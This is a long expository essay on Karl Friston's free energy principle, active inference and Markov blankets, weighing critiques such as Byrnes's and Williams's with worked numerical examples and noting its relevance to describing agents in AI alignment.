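# Karl Friston's free energy principle as a theory of agency, and its use in AI alignment

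## What the free energy principle says and whether it can be tested

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of systems that keep their form over time. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has been developing it since the mid-2000s. According to the principle, we can describe any such system as minimizing variational free energy, a quantity from statistics that measures roughly how badly the system's sensory states fit a model of their causes. Friston first applied the idea to the cerebral cortex. He and his colleagues later extended it to cells, plants, social networks and, in the most general version, anything that persists. They also used it to build active inference, a theory of action in which an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. Some people who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) are interested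 in the theory because it offers a way to describe an agent's beliefs and goals without knowing how the agent is built.

### Origins in neuroscience

The oldest idea in the free energy principle is Hermann von Helmholtz's proposal, from the 1860s, that perception is unconscious inference, in which the brain works out what most likely caused the ambiguous data from the senses. A statistician would now approach this with Bayes' theorem, but exact answers to such problems usually take too much computation. In the 1990s, machine learning researchers got around this with variational methods, in which a program starts with a guessed probability distribution and adjusts it to be as close as possible to the correct one. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues named a neural network that used this approach the Helmholtz machine.

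Friston's 2005 theory of cortical responses proposed that higher areas of the cortex send predictions down, lower areas send errors back up, and this exchange amounts to variational inference. This was a hypothesis about brain tissue that could turn out to be false. In a 2006 paper, quoted in Williams (2021), *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, Friston and colleagues noted that earlier work had offered free energy as a mechanism, and suggested the stronger claim that minimizing it is "mandatory in biological systems". In the title of a 2010 paper, Friston asked whether the principle was "a unified brain theory". In 2013 he extended the argument to living systems in general, and by 2019 to every bounded thing that lasts.

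### Surprise and its upper bound

A *generative model* is a joint probability distribution p(o,s) over observations o and the hidden causes s that produce them. *Surprise* here means −ln p(o), the negative log probability of an observation under that model, not the feeling. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

To compute its surprise exactly, a system would have to add up the probability of the observation over every combination of hidden causes. With a hundred yes-or-no causes, that makes about 10^30 terms. *Variational free energy* avoids the sum. Take any distribution q(s) over the causes, to serve as the current belief, and define

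F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

where E_q means the average under q. Since p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), we can rewrite this as

F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief q is from the exact posterior p(s|o), the belief given by Bayes' theorem. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. F is surprise plus this divergence, so it can never be lower than surprise. Machine learning researchers call −F the evidence lower bound and routinely use it to train models.

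Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.8 to its surroundings being warm and 0.2 to their being cold. Shivering has a probability of 0.1 in the warm and 0.7 in the cold. The animal shivers. Under the model, the total probability of shivering is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, so the surprise is −ln 0.22, or 1.51 nats. F depends on what the animal goes on to believe:

| Belief (warm, cold) | Penalty for inexact belief | F |
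|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20 (the prior, unchanged) | 0.40 | 1.91 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| 0.36, 0.64 (the exact posterior) | 0 | 1.51 |
| 0.10, 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.70 |

Overshooting also raises F. No belief can bring F below 1.51, because changing a belief about the weather does not stop the shivering. To lower F further, the animal has to stop shivering, for example by moving into the sun. Under the same model, not shivering has a surprise of only 0.25 nats.

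### From persisting to inferring

So far this is ordinary statistics. Friston's distinctive step goes from "this system persists" to "this system looks as if it infers the causes of its sensations". Colombo and Wright (2018), in *First principles in the life sciences*, reconstruct the reasoning premise by premise. In outline:

1. A system that persists keeps certain variables within bounds while its surroundings fluctuate. Friston and Klaas Stephan imagine a snowflake with wings, which holds its altitude and stays frozen where an ordinary snowflake would drift down and melt.
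2. Give each of the system's states a probability that reflects how often the system is in it. Persisting then means staying among the probable states, which is to say keeping average surprise low.
3. The system cannot compute surprise, but free energy sets a ceiling on it, and the system can change its free energy by changing its internal states or by acting. So it must minimize free energy.
4. Minimizing free energy over internal states is approximate Bayesian inference. So the system behaves as if it had beliefs about what lies outside it.

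*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022), which Friston co-wrote, uses "belief" only to mean a probability density, without implying that the system holds anything to be true.

The argument assumes that a system has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, and that the inside and outside are statistically independent given the state of that boundary. Whether organisms have such a boundary is disputed. The argument also assumes that the system is in a nonequilibrium steady state, in which matter and energy keep flowing through it but the probability of finding it in any given state stays the same over time. In 2013 Friston also assumed ergodicity, which means that the share of time a system spends in a state equals the probability of finding it there at a random moment.

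Step 3 is also weak. A reviewer suggested to Colombo and Wright that the mathematics may support only the converse claim, that minimizing free energy is enough to minimize surprise. Colombo and Wright accept that the deduction would then be invalid. For example, the shivering animal could sit in the sun all day, rarely shiver, and keep its surprise low while holding a very inaccurate belief about the weather. Its free energy would then be higher than necessary. Later formulations largely close this gap by definition. Ramstead and colleagues use a function called the synchronization map to pair internal states with external ones, and they use that pairing to define the system's "beliefs". This makes the derivation safer, but it also makes it harder to argue that the system itself is inferring anything.

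### Is it a tautology, and does that matter?

Nobody on Friston's side thinks an experiment could refute the principle. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a sympathetic exposition, describes it as "(almost) tautological" and compares it with Hamilton's principle of least action. People don't learn to throw a ball from the principle of least action, but a physicist can use it to simulate a particular throw. Similarly, a researcher who combines the free energy principle with a specific generative model has a theory that experiments could refute.

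Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about brain-like AI, thinks this concedes too much. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls it "an unfalsifiable tautology" and adds that the same is true of every proved theorem. What he wants to know is whether the tautology is any help. Noether's theorem, which attaches a conserved quantity to every symmetry in the laws of physics, plainly is. Ask a physicist to show from scratch that a molecule drifting alone in space keeps its angular momentum, and the answer will come out looking much like the general proof of Noether's theorem. A pointless bit of mathematical trivia, by contrast, never comes up unless someone brings it up. Byrnes puts the free energy principle with the trivia, since he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that wasn't easier to discuss without it. He also doubts that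 a principle which fits bacteria and people equally well is a good place to start on the human cortex. (His complaints about treating thermostats as predictors, and about running together what we want and what we expect, concern active inference.)

Byrnes does not object to the idea that the cortex performs approximate Bayesian inference, which he regards as a substantive hypothesis that could be true or false. To test a claim that the free energy principle implies organisms do X, he suggests imagining a very simple thing that regulates itself and holds together but does not do X. If such a thing is possible, the principle doesn't imply X.

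Ramstead and colleagues also use Noether's theorem, but to argue the opposite. In physics, they write, dynamics describe how something moves, a mechanical theory gives the equations behind the movement, and a principle explains why those equations hold. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) quotes them at length on testing. They say a principle is a piece of mathematics that scientists apply "more or less fruitfully", and testing begins when someone links the parts of a resulting model to measurements. Even then, in their view, scientists mostly compare how well the data support various models, and do less to refute any one of them.

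Up to this point the two sides barely disagree, but they differ on whether the principle has in fact been fruitful. The reply to Byrnes cites DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which Kagan and colleagues used an electrode array to connect cultures of human or rodent neurons to a simulated game of Pong. They drew on active inference in the work, and they found apparent learning within five minutes of play that did not appear in control conditions. The cultures could have failed to learn, but that would not have forced anyone to give up the free energy principle. The reply also concedes that it should be possible to make sense of the result without the principle, just less easily. The evidence is therefore one disputable case on one side and Byrnes's report of his own experience on the other, and neither settles much.

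Colombo and Wright think the principle can avoid the charge of tautology. If we take its probabilities as physical propensities, like the tendency of a die to land on an odd number, then it yields fallible predictions about which organisms will survive. But this reading requires someone to say what a propensity is and to specify in advance every state an organism could be in.

### Williams's argument

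Williams accepts nearly all of this defence but still finds a mistake in it. Testable work in the field relies on *process theories*, which describe the mechanism by which a particular system works. The best known is predictive coding. To get from the free energy principle to predictive coding, a theorist has to make assumptions that don't follow from the principle: that the brain's generative model is hierarchical, that its distributions are bell curves which the brain encodes by mean and precision, that non-adjacent levels of the hierarchy are independent of each other, and that particular cortical circuits carry out the computation.

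Williams separates two readings of the principle. On the descriptive reading, we can redescribe any self-organizing system as if it minimized free energy. On the explanatory reading, the system keeps itself going through mechanisms that carry out variational inference. The descriptive claim only restates the fact that the system persists, so it may well hold of everything, but it has no bearing on how a brain works. The explanatory claim would be very informative for neuroscience, but it is false as a generalization. The Watt governor, for example, regulates a steam engine with spinning arms that respond to the engine's speed. People build these governors, so we know every part, and no part contains a probabilistic model. The principle therefore doesn't both apply to everything and constrain theories of the brain on either reading. Williams concludes that there is no "high road", as Friston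 has called it, from the conditions of existence to predictive processing.

One of Williams's reviewers objected that science has respectable explanations that ignore mechanism. Fisher's principle, for example, uses a mathematical argument to explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. Williams answers that Fisher's argument still depends on a contingent fact, that selection favours some reproductive strategies over others. The derivation of the free energy principle doesn't depend on any such fact.

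The philosopher Jakob Hohwy makes the more interesting reply. In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, he had described the principle as "hostage to empirical fortune", while allowing that it might strike people as "too ambitious or too trivial". In the later work that Williams discusses, Hohwy accepts that no evidence bears on the principle itself and treats it as a guide for building process theories, which also rely on assumptions about particular systems. Williams responds that those assumptions then need their own evidence. The principle gives no reason to look for mechanisms that minimize free energy rather than any other kind.

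This seems right as a point about justification, but the principle can still be a source of hypotheses. Williams grants that the formalism has inspired many models of learning, perception and decision-making. But Williams also cites a review that found the evidence for such models highly controversial even in the case of perception, and critics who complain that modellers redescribe known phenomena without testing their models against rivals. Colombo and Wright similarly report that experiments on predictive coding do not rule out other ways for neurons to do Bayesian inference. They add that predictive coding is a theory about layers of neurons, so it could hardly be how a bacterium minimizes free energy.

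### Organisms that do not hold still

All of this assumes a steady state, an assumption that Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) question in *Laying down a forking path*. They belong to the enactive school, which treats cognition as something an organism does over a history in which it and its environment keep changing each other. They are replying to several papers that claim the free energy principle is compatible with that view or even absorbs it.

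Di Paolo and colleagues object that a system in a steady state has no history in the relevant sense. If it is disturbed, it may return to that state, and the effects of the disturbance eventually disappear. But when a caterpillar becomes a moth or a crawling infant starts to walk, the variables themselves change, not just their values, and so do the constraints on them and the laws that relate them. They argue that the steady-state assumption conflicts with the enactive notion of adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself and its relation to its surroundings so as to avoid death. An adaptive act changes the parameters under which the organism was in danger, and a system whose parameters have changed has left its steady state. They offer no proof of impossibility, and they accept the use of free energy models on particular sets of data.

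Colombo and Wright report a related objection from organicists, the biologists and philosophers who hold that nobody can list an organism's possible states in advance. They also repeat a question from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who asked whether the first amphibian out of the water should have dived back in, since dry land was about as surprising to it as anything could be.

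Defenders have two answers. First, the philosopher Andy Clark proposed treating the insect's whole life cycle as the thing that minimizes free energy, though Di Paolo and colleagues point out that Clark himself noticed this strains the idea of a steady state. Second, in 2022 Friston and colleagues reformulated the principle in terms of paths through time, so that it covers systems with no steady state, and the reply to Byrnes warns against judging the principle on earlier work. The reformulation answers the objection as stated, but a theorist still has to say which paths are typical of a given kind of thing, and that seems to require a fixed set of variables to describe them. The enactive complaint is partly that the variables themselves change, so it probably still applies in some form.

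Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at Edinburgh, raises a different objection, first in a doctoral thesis and then in a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Even if organisms were perfectly stable, stability would not distinguish them from pendulums. In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) compares a bacterium with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which forecasts demand and holds the lines at 400 kilovolts. If the power fails, the centre's transistors and copper wires stay intact and it can start up again later, but a bacterium's enzymes and membrane fall apart without the metabolism that they themselves make possible. Nave argues that a theory which defines existence as stability cannot account for this difference, so its supporters must either treat all talk of goals as a convenient fiction or attribute goals to pendulums. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*,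 take this criticism further and propose an alternative in which a living system's partial disorganization allows it to reorganize in ways nobody could have specified beforehand.

A defender can accept the first of Nave's options without much difficulty. Ramstead and colleagues already write that the principle starts from a stipulated definition of a "thing" and is not a metaphysical statement about what things really are. But a definition that covers pendulums does not distinguish agents from other things. The reply to Byrnes is sympathetic to Friston but accepts this point. It concludes that the free energy principle is not in itself a theory of agency, but that active inference, which adds beliefs about the future, is such a theory, inspired by the principle but not derived from it.

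Ramstead has also since become more guarded. In his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) of 17 September, he still calls the principle potentially "extremely useful", but promises to explain why in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype". He notes that people have taken it to be, among other things, an empirical principle, a foundation for new physical theories, a theory of consciousness and a formal semantics, and says it is hard to see how all of these could be true at once. He also mentions the detractors' charge that the work explains data only after the fact, but doesn't say whether they are right.

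## How active inference turns predictions into goals

Variational free energy measures how well a belief fits observations the agent has already made. It can't rank plans by itself, because the agent hasn't yet observed their outcomes. Active inference therefore adds a second quantity, *expected free energy*, and a distribution of *prior preferences*, which assigns higher probabilities to the future outcomes the agent favours more. The agent then plans as if it expected the outcomes it favours.

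Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, gave an everyday example in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Someone predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but they aren't holding one yet, so the prediction is in error. They can remove the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. Kulveit thinks most neuroscientists now accept that brains predict their sensory input. The claim that the same machinery produces action is more controversial.

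### The algorithm

Many simulations use a version with separate time steps and a finite number of states, which Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, set out in full. The agent's generative model contains one table of how likely each observation is in each state, and another of how each action changes the state. The designer also supplies the prior preferences and a list of policies, where a policy is a sequence of actions. At each time step the agent does the following:

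1. It infers the present state, by adjusting its beliefs to minimize variational free energy.
2. It runs the model forward under each policy to predict the outcomes.
3. It works out the expected free energy of those outcomes and adds it up over the future steps.
4. It gives the policies with the lowest totals the highest probability, and acts on them.

In Torresan and colleagues' version of step 4, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend each action and takes the action with the largest sum. It also favours policies that fit the observations so far. From time to time, it uses its experience to correct the two tables.

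For a single future step, the expected free energy of a policy is

G = KL(Q(o) || P(o)) + E_Q[H(p(o|s))]

Q(o) is the distribution of outcomes that the agent predicts under the policy, and P(o) is the distribution it prefers. The first term, *risk*, is the divergence between them. The second, *ambiguity*, is the average entropy H of observations given the state, or how uncertain the agent would be about what it will observe even if it knew the true state. (Torresan and colleagues also subtract terms for what the agent expects to learn about its tables.)

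These agents look around before they act partly to reduce ambiguity. Suppose an animal knows that one of two bushes has berries but doesn't know which. It can walk over and look, which gives the right answer 95% of the time, or glance from far away, which gives the right answer 50% of the time. It doesn't mind which bush has the berries, so neither policy carries any risk. The close look has an ambiguity of 0.20 nats and the distant glance 0.69, so the animal walks over, even though looking provides no food.

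We can also write G as the average of −ln P(o) minus the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. The expected gain is 0.49 nats for the close look and zero for the glance. Reinforcement learning researchers often add a curiosity bonus by hand, and supporters of active inference count it as an advantage that their formula already includes one.

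### The dark room

If organisms minimize surprise, why don't they find an empty, dark, silent room and stay there? Nothing happens in such a room, so it should be very easy to predict.

Take an animal that can stay in the room or go out to forage. If it stays, it expects to be fed with probability 0.1 and hungry with probability 0.9. If it forages, it expects 0.7 and 0.3. It always knows whether it is hungry, so ambiguity is zero and only risk counts. With a preference of 0.9 for being fed, the risk of staying is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.76 nats. Other preferences give other scores:

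| Preferred probability of being fed | Score for staying | Score for foraging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.15 | forage |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | forage |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.03 | stay |

The room is equally predictable in every row, so the animal's fixed preferences determine whether it leaves. Even the indifferent animal in the middle row goes out, because a flat preference favours the policy with the less predictable outcome. Nothing in the formula itself draws an animal to dull places or to food.

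*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses why agents that minimize surprise don't all seek out dark rooms and stay there. It takes the form of a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma. If we calculate surprise from the raw frequencies of sensory data, agents should shut out the world. If we allow the agent any model we like, the problem disappears, but the claim that agents reduce surprise becomes true by definition. Friston takes the second option. He argues that surprise exists only relative to a model, so an animal that predicts a stimulating environment will find a dark room surprising and leave, while cave-dwelling animals, which have a different model, will stay. He says the tautology is deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection,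 where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Clark largely agrees, but worries that the account is "a little bit too accommodating", since it fits an enormous range of possible creatures.

Sun and Firestone reopened the argument in 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*. Following the philosopher Colin Klein, they argue that hunger won't drive a surprise-minimizer out of the room, because someone lying there can predict that they will get hungrier and then die. Sun and Firestone accept that a prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would get the agent out, but they object that a theorist could explain anything this way. The theorist could say that we dance because we predict that we won't keep still, or that we give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds. They compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves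 because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

Another question is why a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink should go and find water, when it could stop predicting that it will drink. Perhaps evidence can't change this prediction. But people go without water during religious fasts and hunger strikes, and they seem to do so by revising that prediction.

### Optimism and desire

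Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that agents have to be somewhat optimistic about their own future, and that a prediction works more like a goal the more precision (roughly, confidence) it carries. Predictions about blood sugar carry high precision from birth, while habits and social learning raise the precision of other predictions. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily outweighs the bodily one. If a child sees herself as a maths whiz and finds out she isn't, she revises that expectation, and it becomes less like a goal and more like an ordinary belief.

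Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different answer in *Curious Inferences*, based on information gain. An agent that minimizes expected free energy over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, so it will put up with some surprise now to avoid more later. They admit that this may not explain in detail why people read poetry or ride rollercoasters.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone are not persuaded by the reply from Seth and colleagues. They imagine a Homeostatic Room, with a nutrient drip and a thermostat, where every bodily prediction comes true, and they doubt that anyone would stay. They argue that calling a prediction optimistic means that it matches what the agent wants, so the reply brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. They also object that Seth and colleagues never say how long the long term is. A terminally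 ill patient who finally takes a dream trip has little time left in which to make better predictions. Even *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which is sympathetic to the free energy principle, objects to the word "optimism" here, because an agent that seeks out dark rooms also expects to reach its characteristic state, and nobody would call that expectation optimistic.

One objection to treating goals as predictions is that people sometimes act to prevent what they predict. For example, someone who predicts that they will drink too much on an evening out may take less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make them drink more. In December 2024, Steven Byrnes added a similar objection to *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, arguing that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. He had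 never seen a supporter deal with this in a way that made sense to him.

The algorithm handles Sun and Firestone's example easily. Q(o) can give a high probability to getting drunk while P(o) gives it a low one, and the agent will then choose the policy of taking less cash. But this requires two distributions, one that changes with the evidence and one that stays fixed, which function as belief and desire. They are still different kinds of state even if both are called predictions. So Sun and Firestone seem to be right to reject the grand claim that prediction alone can replace belief and desire, even though their example isn't a problem for the working models. Van de Cruys and colleagues could say that the two differ only in precision, but they would then need to explain what sets the precision without appealing to what the agent wants, and their letter only sketches such an explanation.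 Klein, commenting on the exchange, adds that a theory can get behaviour right and still be wrong about how brains produce it.

### Where the preferences come from

Kulveit tells Filan that an active inference system with no added preferences would explore a little and then mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. This is true of a system that minimizes surprise under its own learned model but, as the middle row of the table shows, not of one with a flat P(o). The usual remedy in the literature is what Kulveit calls "fixed priors", a name he considers very unfortunate. For example, evolution fixes the prediction that body temperature will be normal. Being cold doesn't revise that prediction, so the only way to remove the error is to get warm.

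Kulveit guesses that simple animals had chemical control systems for temperature, food and mating long before they had large brains. When a general-purpose predictor evolved, it only had to be connected to those older systems. DNA can't hold enough information to specify a career, but it can probably specify that an animal should eat, mate and avoid injury. Other goals are learned from experience. For example, a person learns that they usually wear a sweater at ten degrees, and this belief starts to work as a goal when they are about to go out. This account is plausible, but it makes the older control systems the source of the goals, and Kulveit describes those systems in the ordinary terms of control theory.

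In simulations, people write the preferences themselves. Torresan and colleagues say that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, though they cite a few attempts to change that. They tested how much the choice of preferences matters by having agents cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. Six of the 256 possible four-move policies reached the goal. The team trained ten agents with each type of preference for 200 episodes. When they put nearly all of the preference on a single square for each step, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. When they set a goal for each step but spread the preference over the surrounding squares, some agents still failed occasionally. When they specified only the final square, success rates fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes, but these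 agents learned more about the grid and found all six routes.

The agents with only a final goal also sometimes rated policies that failed above policies that worked. They had rarely tried the failing policies, so their predictions about them were vague, and a vague prediction diverges less from a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong square does. Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing down preferences amounts to designing a reward function, and that goal-directed behaviour doesn't emerge from minimizing free energy alone.

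### Does expected free energy follow from the principle?

Friston and others have argued that it must. If a system minimizes free energy, the only consistent belief it can have about its own future actions is that they will minimize free energy too, and since the future is uncertain, it has to minimize the expected value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the demand for a free energy of the future but show that expected free energy isn't the obvious candidate. If we carry the ordinary definition over to a future time, we get

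FEF = E_Q[ln Q(s|o) − ln P(o,s)]

which they call the free energy of the future. Here P(o,s) is the generative model after the agent's preferences have biased it. Expected free energy has Q(s), the belief *before* the observation, where FEF has Q(s|o), the belief after it. The change looks small, but it means that

G = FEF − expected information gain

FEF penalizes learning, and the curiosity in G comes from subtracting that penalty. In the berry example, FEF is 0.69 for both the close look and the distant glance, so an animal minimizing FEF has no reason to walk over. FEF is also an upper bound on expected surprise, as variational free energy is on present surprise. G is normally a lower bound, so minimizing it can widen the gap between G and expected surprise, which the agent is supposed to minimize.

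*Curious Inferences* says that the information-seeking terms arise naturally and were not added by hand. But three of its four authors also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which says that the information-seeking term is there "by construction". This weakens one of the answers to the dark room problem.

Millidge and colleagues propose replacing G with the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, over both states and observations. This divergence has the same information gain term as G and becomes ordinary free energy once an observation arrives, so an agent could use a single objective for perceiving and planning. They suggest one could argue that the free energy principle requires this version. But this version needs two generative models, an accurate one and one biased towards what the agent wants, and the principle doesn't specify how to choose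 the bias.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, by Roman Leventov, reaches a similar view from Friston's side of the debate. In the 2022 path-based formulation, a system's internal states encode beliefs about what is happening outside it over the same period, not about the future. Leventov quotes the sentence in which Friston and colleagues go from there to expected free energy and finds it unconvincing, so he treats active inference as only inspired by the principle. Where preferences come from and why a system should act on them are then assumptions of active inference, which he considers no more arbitrary than those of reinforcement learning.

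### Control theory and reinforcement learning

Byrnes also has a more practical objection, which he illustrates with a thermostat. He asks what happens if its spring is a bit sticky, if two thermostats control one heater that runs only when both call for heat (or when either does), or if the heater can switch on only once an hour. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller can answer quickly. For example, if both thermostats must call for heat, the room settles near the lower setting. Byrnes bets that someone who thinks of the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature would struggle to answer.

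Leventov doesn't attempt the quiz. He replies that control theory works well for machines that engineers design, and much less well for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. He may be right, but his reply concedes that control theory works well for the thermostat. To describe the two-thermostat system as active inference, we would have to say what temperature the whole system predicts. The easiest way to do that is to work out what temperature the room settles at and call that the prediction.

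Byrnes makes the same point about a lizard that moves to warm places when cold and to cool places when hot. If its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm with temperature as the reward, he sees no reason to add that the lizard predicts a steady body temperature. Leventov objects that nobody has shown that lizards work this way, but this doesn't answer Byrnes, who was describing a hypothetical lizard. Leventov's better argument is that active inference is the more general theory. It becomes a known form of reinforcement learning when observations are unambiguous, so a theorist can use it without first deciding which kind of agent the lizard is.

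Active inference is close to reward maximization. As Torresan and colleagues note, we can turn rewards into preferences by making the probability of each outcome proportional to the exponential of its reward. The animal that prefers to be fed with probability 0.9 then has a reward for food that is ln 9, or 2.2, higher than its reward for hunger. But with a soft preference like this one, the animal chooses a 90% chance of a meal over a certain meal, because the gamble has zero risk and the certain meal has a risk of 0.11 nats. An ordinary reward-maximizer would take the certain meal. A designer can make this effect as small as they like by moving the preference closer to 1, but the agent then behaves more like a reward-maximizer, and active inference mainly adds the search for information.

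Byrnes also objects to covering perception and action with one equation. When a prediction fails, the senses show what the right prediction would have been, and a brain or a program can learn from the difference. He concludes that perception and action need different learning algorithms, because nothing shows which action would have been right when an action fails. Leventov agrees that the two are nearly always separate in practice, but says we should also study the system they form together, since the point of perceiving is to act.

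The algorithm mostly supports Byrnes here, because it uses one quantity to infer the present and another to choose a policy. But he overlooks a way around the second learning problem. The agents in the grid learned how the grid works from ordinary prediction errors and then compared all 256 policies, without ever learning which actions were right. This is practical for four moves, but for twenty there would be about a trillion policies. An agent would then need some shortcut, such as learning from experience which actions tend to work, which is the problem Byrnes started with.

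### DishBrain

Leventov gives DishBrain, a culture of neurons that plays Pong, as an example of a result that is hard to understand without active inference. Electrodes told the culture where the ball was, and its own activity moved the paddle. A hit brought regular, predictable stimulation and a miss brought random stimulation. If neurons act to make their input predictable, they should get better at hitting the ball, which fits the quick learning that Kagan and colleagues reported. In further experiments, they found that the cultures needed structured feedback on the results of their activity to learn.

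The improvement may have been small. A commenter under Leventov's reply, who claimed no expertise in neuroscience, read the paper's charts as showing about one hit per rally on average, with only slightly more after the first five minutes than during them. The paddle seemed to cover almost half of the screen, so a culture that had learned nothing might score about the same. Leventov answered that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract, and that its published critics did not appear to call it a statistical failure.

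Even if the learning was real, it doesn't favour active inference over its closest rival, a form of reinforcement learning that favours varied behaviour. Leventov argues that the only alternative to a theory of agency would be to simulate every connection in the culture, but he grants that nobody could tell these two theories apart at this scale. Random stimulation could simply work as a punishment. To test this, an experimenter could follow each miss with strong but perfectly regular stimulation. If the cultures still learned to avoid missing, predictability would not be the explanation, unless someone then attributed to them a prior preference against strong stimulation. DishBrain supports at most the idea that neurons seek predictable input. It didn't test whether they weigh preferred outcomes against information, as expected free energy requires.

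## Whether a Markov blanket marks the boundary of an agent

Active inference needs a boundary between the agent and its surroundings to determine which variables are observations, which are actions, and which are the hidden causes that the agent has beliefs about. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the boundary. For systems in nature, Friston defines it using a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside.

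### From Pearl to Friston

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in the 1980s for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows to) and its children's other parents. Someone who knows the values of these can learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the network.

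The blanket includes the other parents because they can tell us more about a variable once we know the state of the child they share. Suppose that winter makes cold weather likely, and that cold weather and fever can each make an animal shiver. The blanket of "cold weather" is then the season, the shivering and the fever. Fever is unrelated to the weather, but once we know that the animal is shivering, learning that it has a fever makes cold weather less likely, because the fever already explains the shivering.

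Pearl used Markov blankets to save computation, since a program computing one variable could ignore everything outside that variable's blanket. Friston uses them to mark the boundary of an organism. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) divides a system into external, internal, sensory and active states, with the sensory and active states together forming the blanket. Internal states don't directly influence sensory states, and external states don't directly influence active states. In a bacterium, the membrane is sensory, the protein filaments beneath it are active, and the rest of the cell is internal.

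### Map and territory

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different concepts. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a scientific model, so two scientists who model the same animal with different variables can correctly arrive at different blankets. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. People have used Friston blankets to argue about where the mind ends and to support the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating system.

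Bruineberg and colleagues don't think the mathematics of Markov blankets can justify treating them as the boundaries of agents. They distinguish inference *with* a model, in which a scientist uses the blanket as a tool for studying a system, from inference *within* a model, in which the scientist claims that the organism itself performs inference and that the blanket is literally its boundary. They allow that the second project may be interesting philosophy, but it needs extra metaphysical premises, and its conclusions depend mostly on them.

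Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) that the principle is a map of whatever part of the territory itself behaves like a map. This is a good answer to the charge that putting a model inside the thing being modelled must be a confusion. A biologist's model of a bacterium can include the bacterium's way of tracking sugar. But the reply doesn't help with the boundary, because the biologist still has to choose the variables, and a blanket that depends on that choice can't settle where a mind ends.

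### Why a missing link is not enough

There is also a problem with the map. Friston's 2013 argument assumed that if inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket, they are independent given the blanket. A small example shows why this can fail. Put three variables in a row, outside → blanket → inside. Each decays towards zero at rate 1, responds with strength 1 to the variable before it, and receives random noise with a variance of 2 per unit time:

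dy/dt = −y + noise (outside)

db/dt = −b + y + noise (blanket)

dx/dt = −x + b + noise (inside)

Once the system has settled down, the covariance of outside and inside is 1/4, that of outside and blanket is 1/2, that of blanket and inside is 7/8, and the variance of the blanket is 3/2. The covariance of outside and inside *given* the blanket is therefore

cov(y,x) − cov(y,b) × cov(b,x) / var(b) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24

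It would have to be zero for the middle variable to be a Markov blanket, and it isn't, for the same reason as with the fever. The blanket's present value depends partly on the outside and partly on the blanket's own earlier value, and the inside also depends partly on that earlier value. If the inside is high, the blanket was probably high a moment ago, which accounts for some of its present level and leaves less to attribute to the outside.

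If the influences instead run both ways with equal strength, say 0.5, the covariance of outside and inside is 0.5 and the correction is also 0.5, so their difference is exactly 0. (At strength 1, the feedback would make the variables grow without limit.) So this system has a blanket, but it is at equilibrium, with no net flow through it. The free energy principle is supposed to describe organisms, which die when they reach equilibrium.

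The failure in the one-way chain is small, a correlation of about −0.04, and halving the strength of both links shrinks the covariance from −1/24 to −1/288. Weakly coupled systems therefore nearly have blankets, but Friston's derivation used exact blankets.

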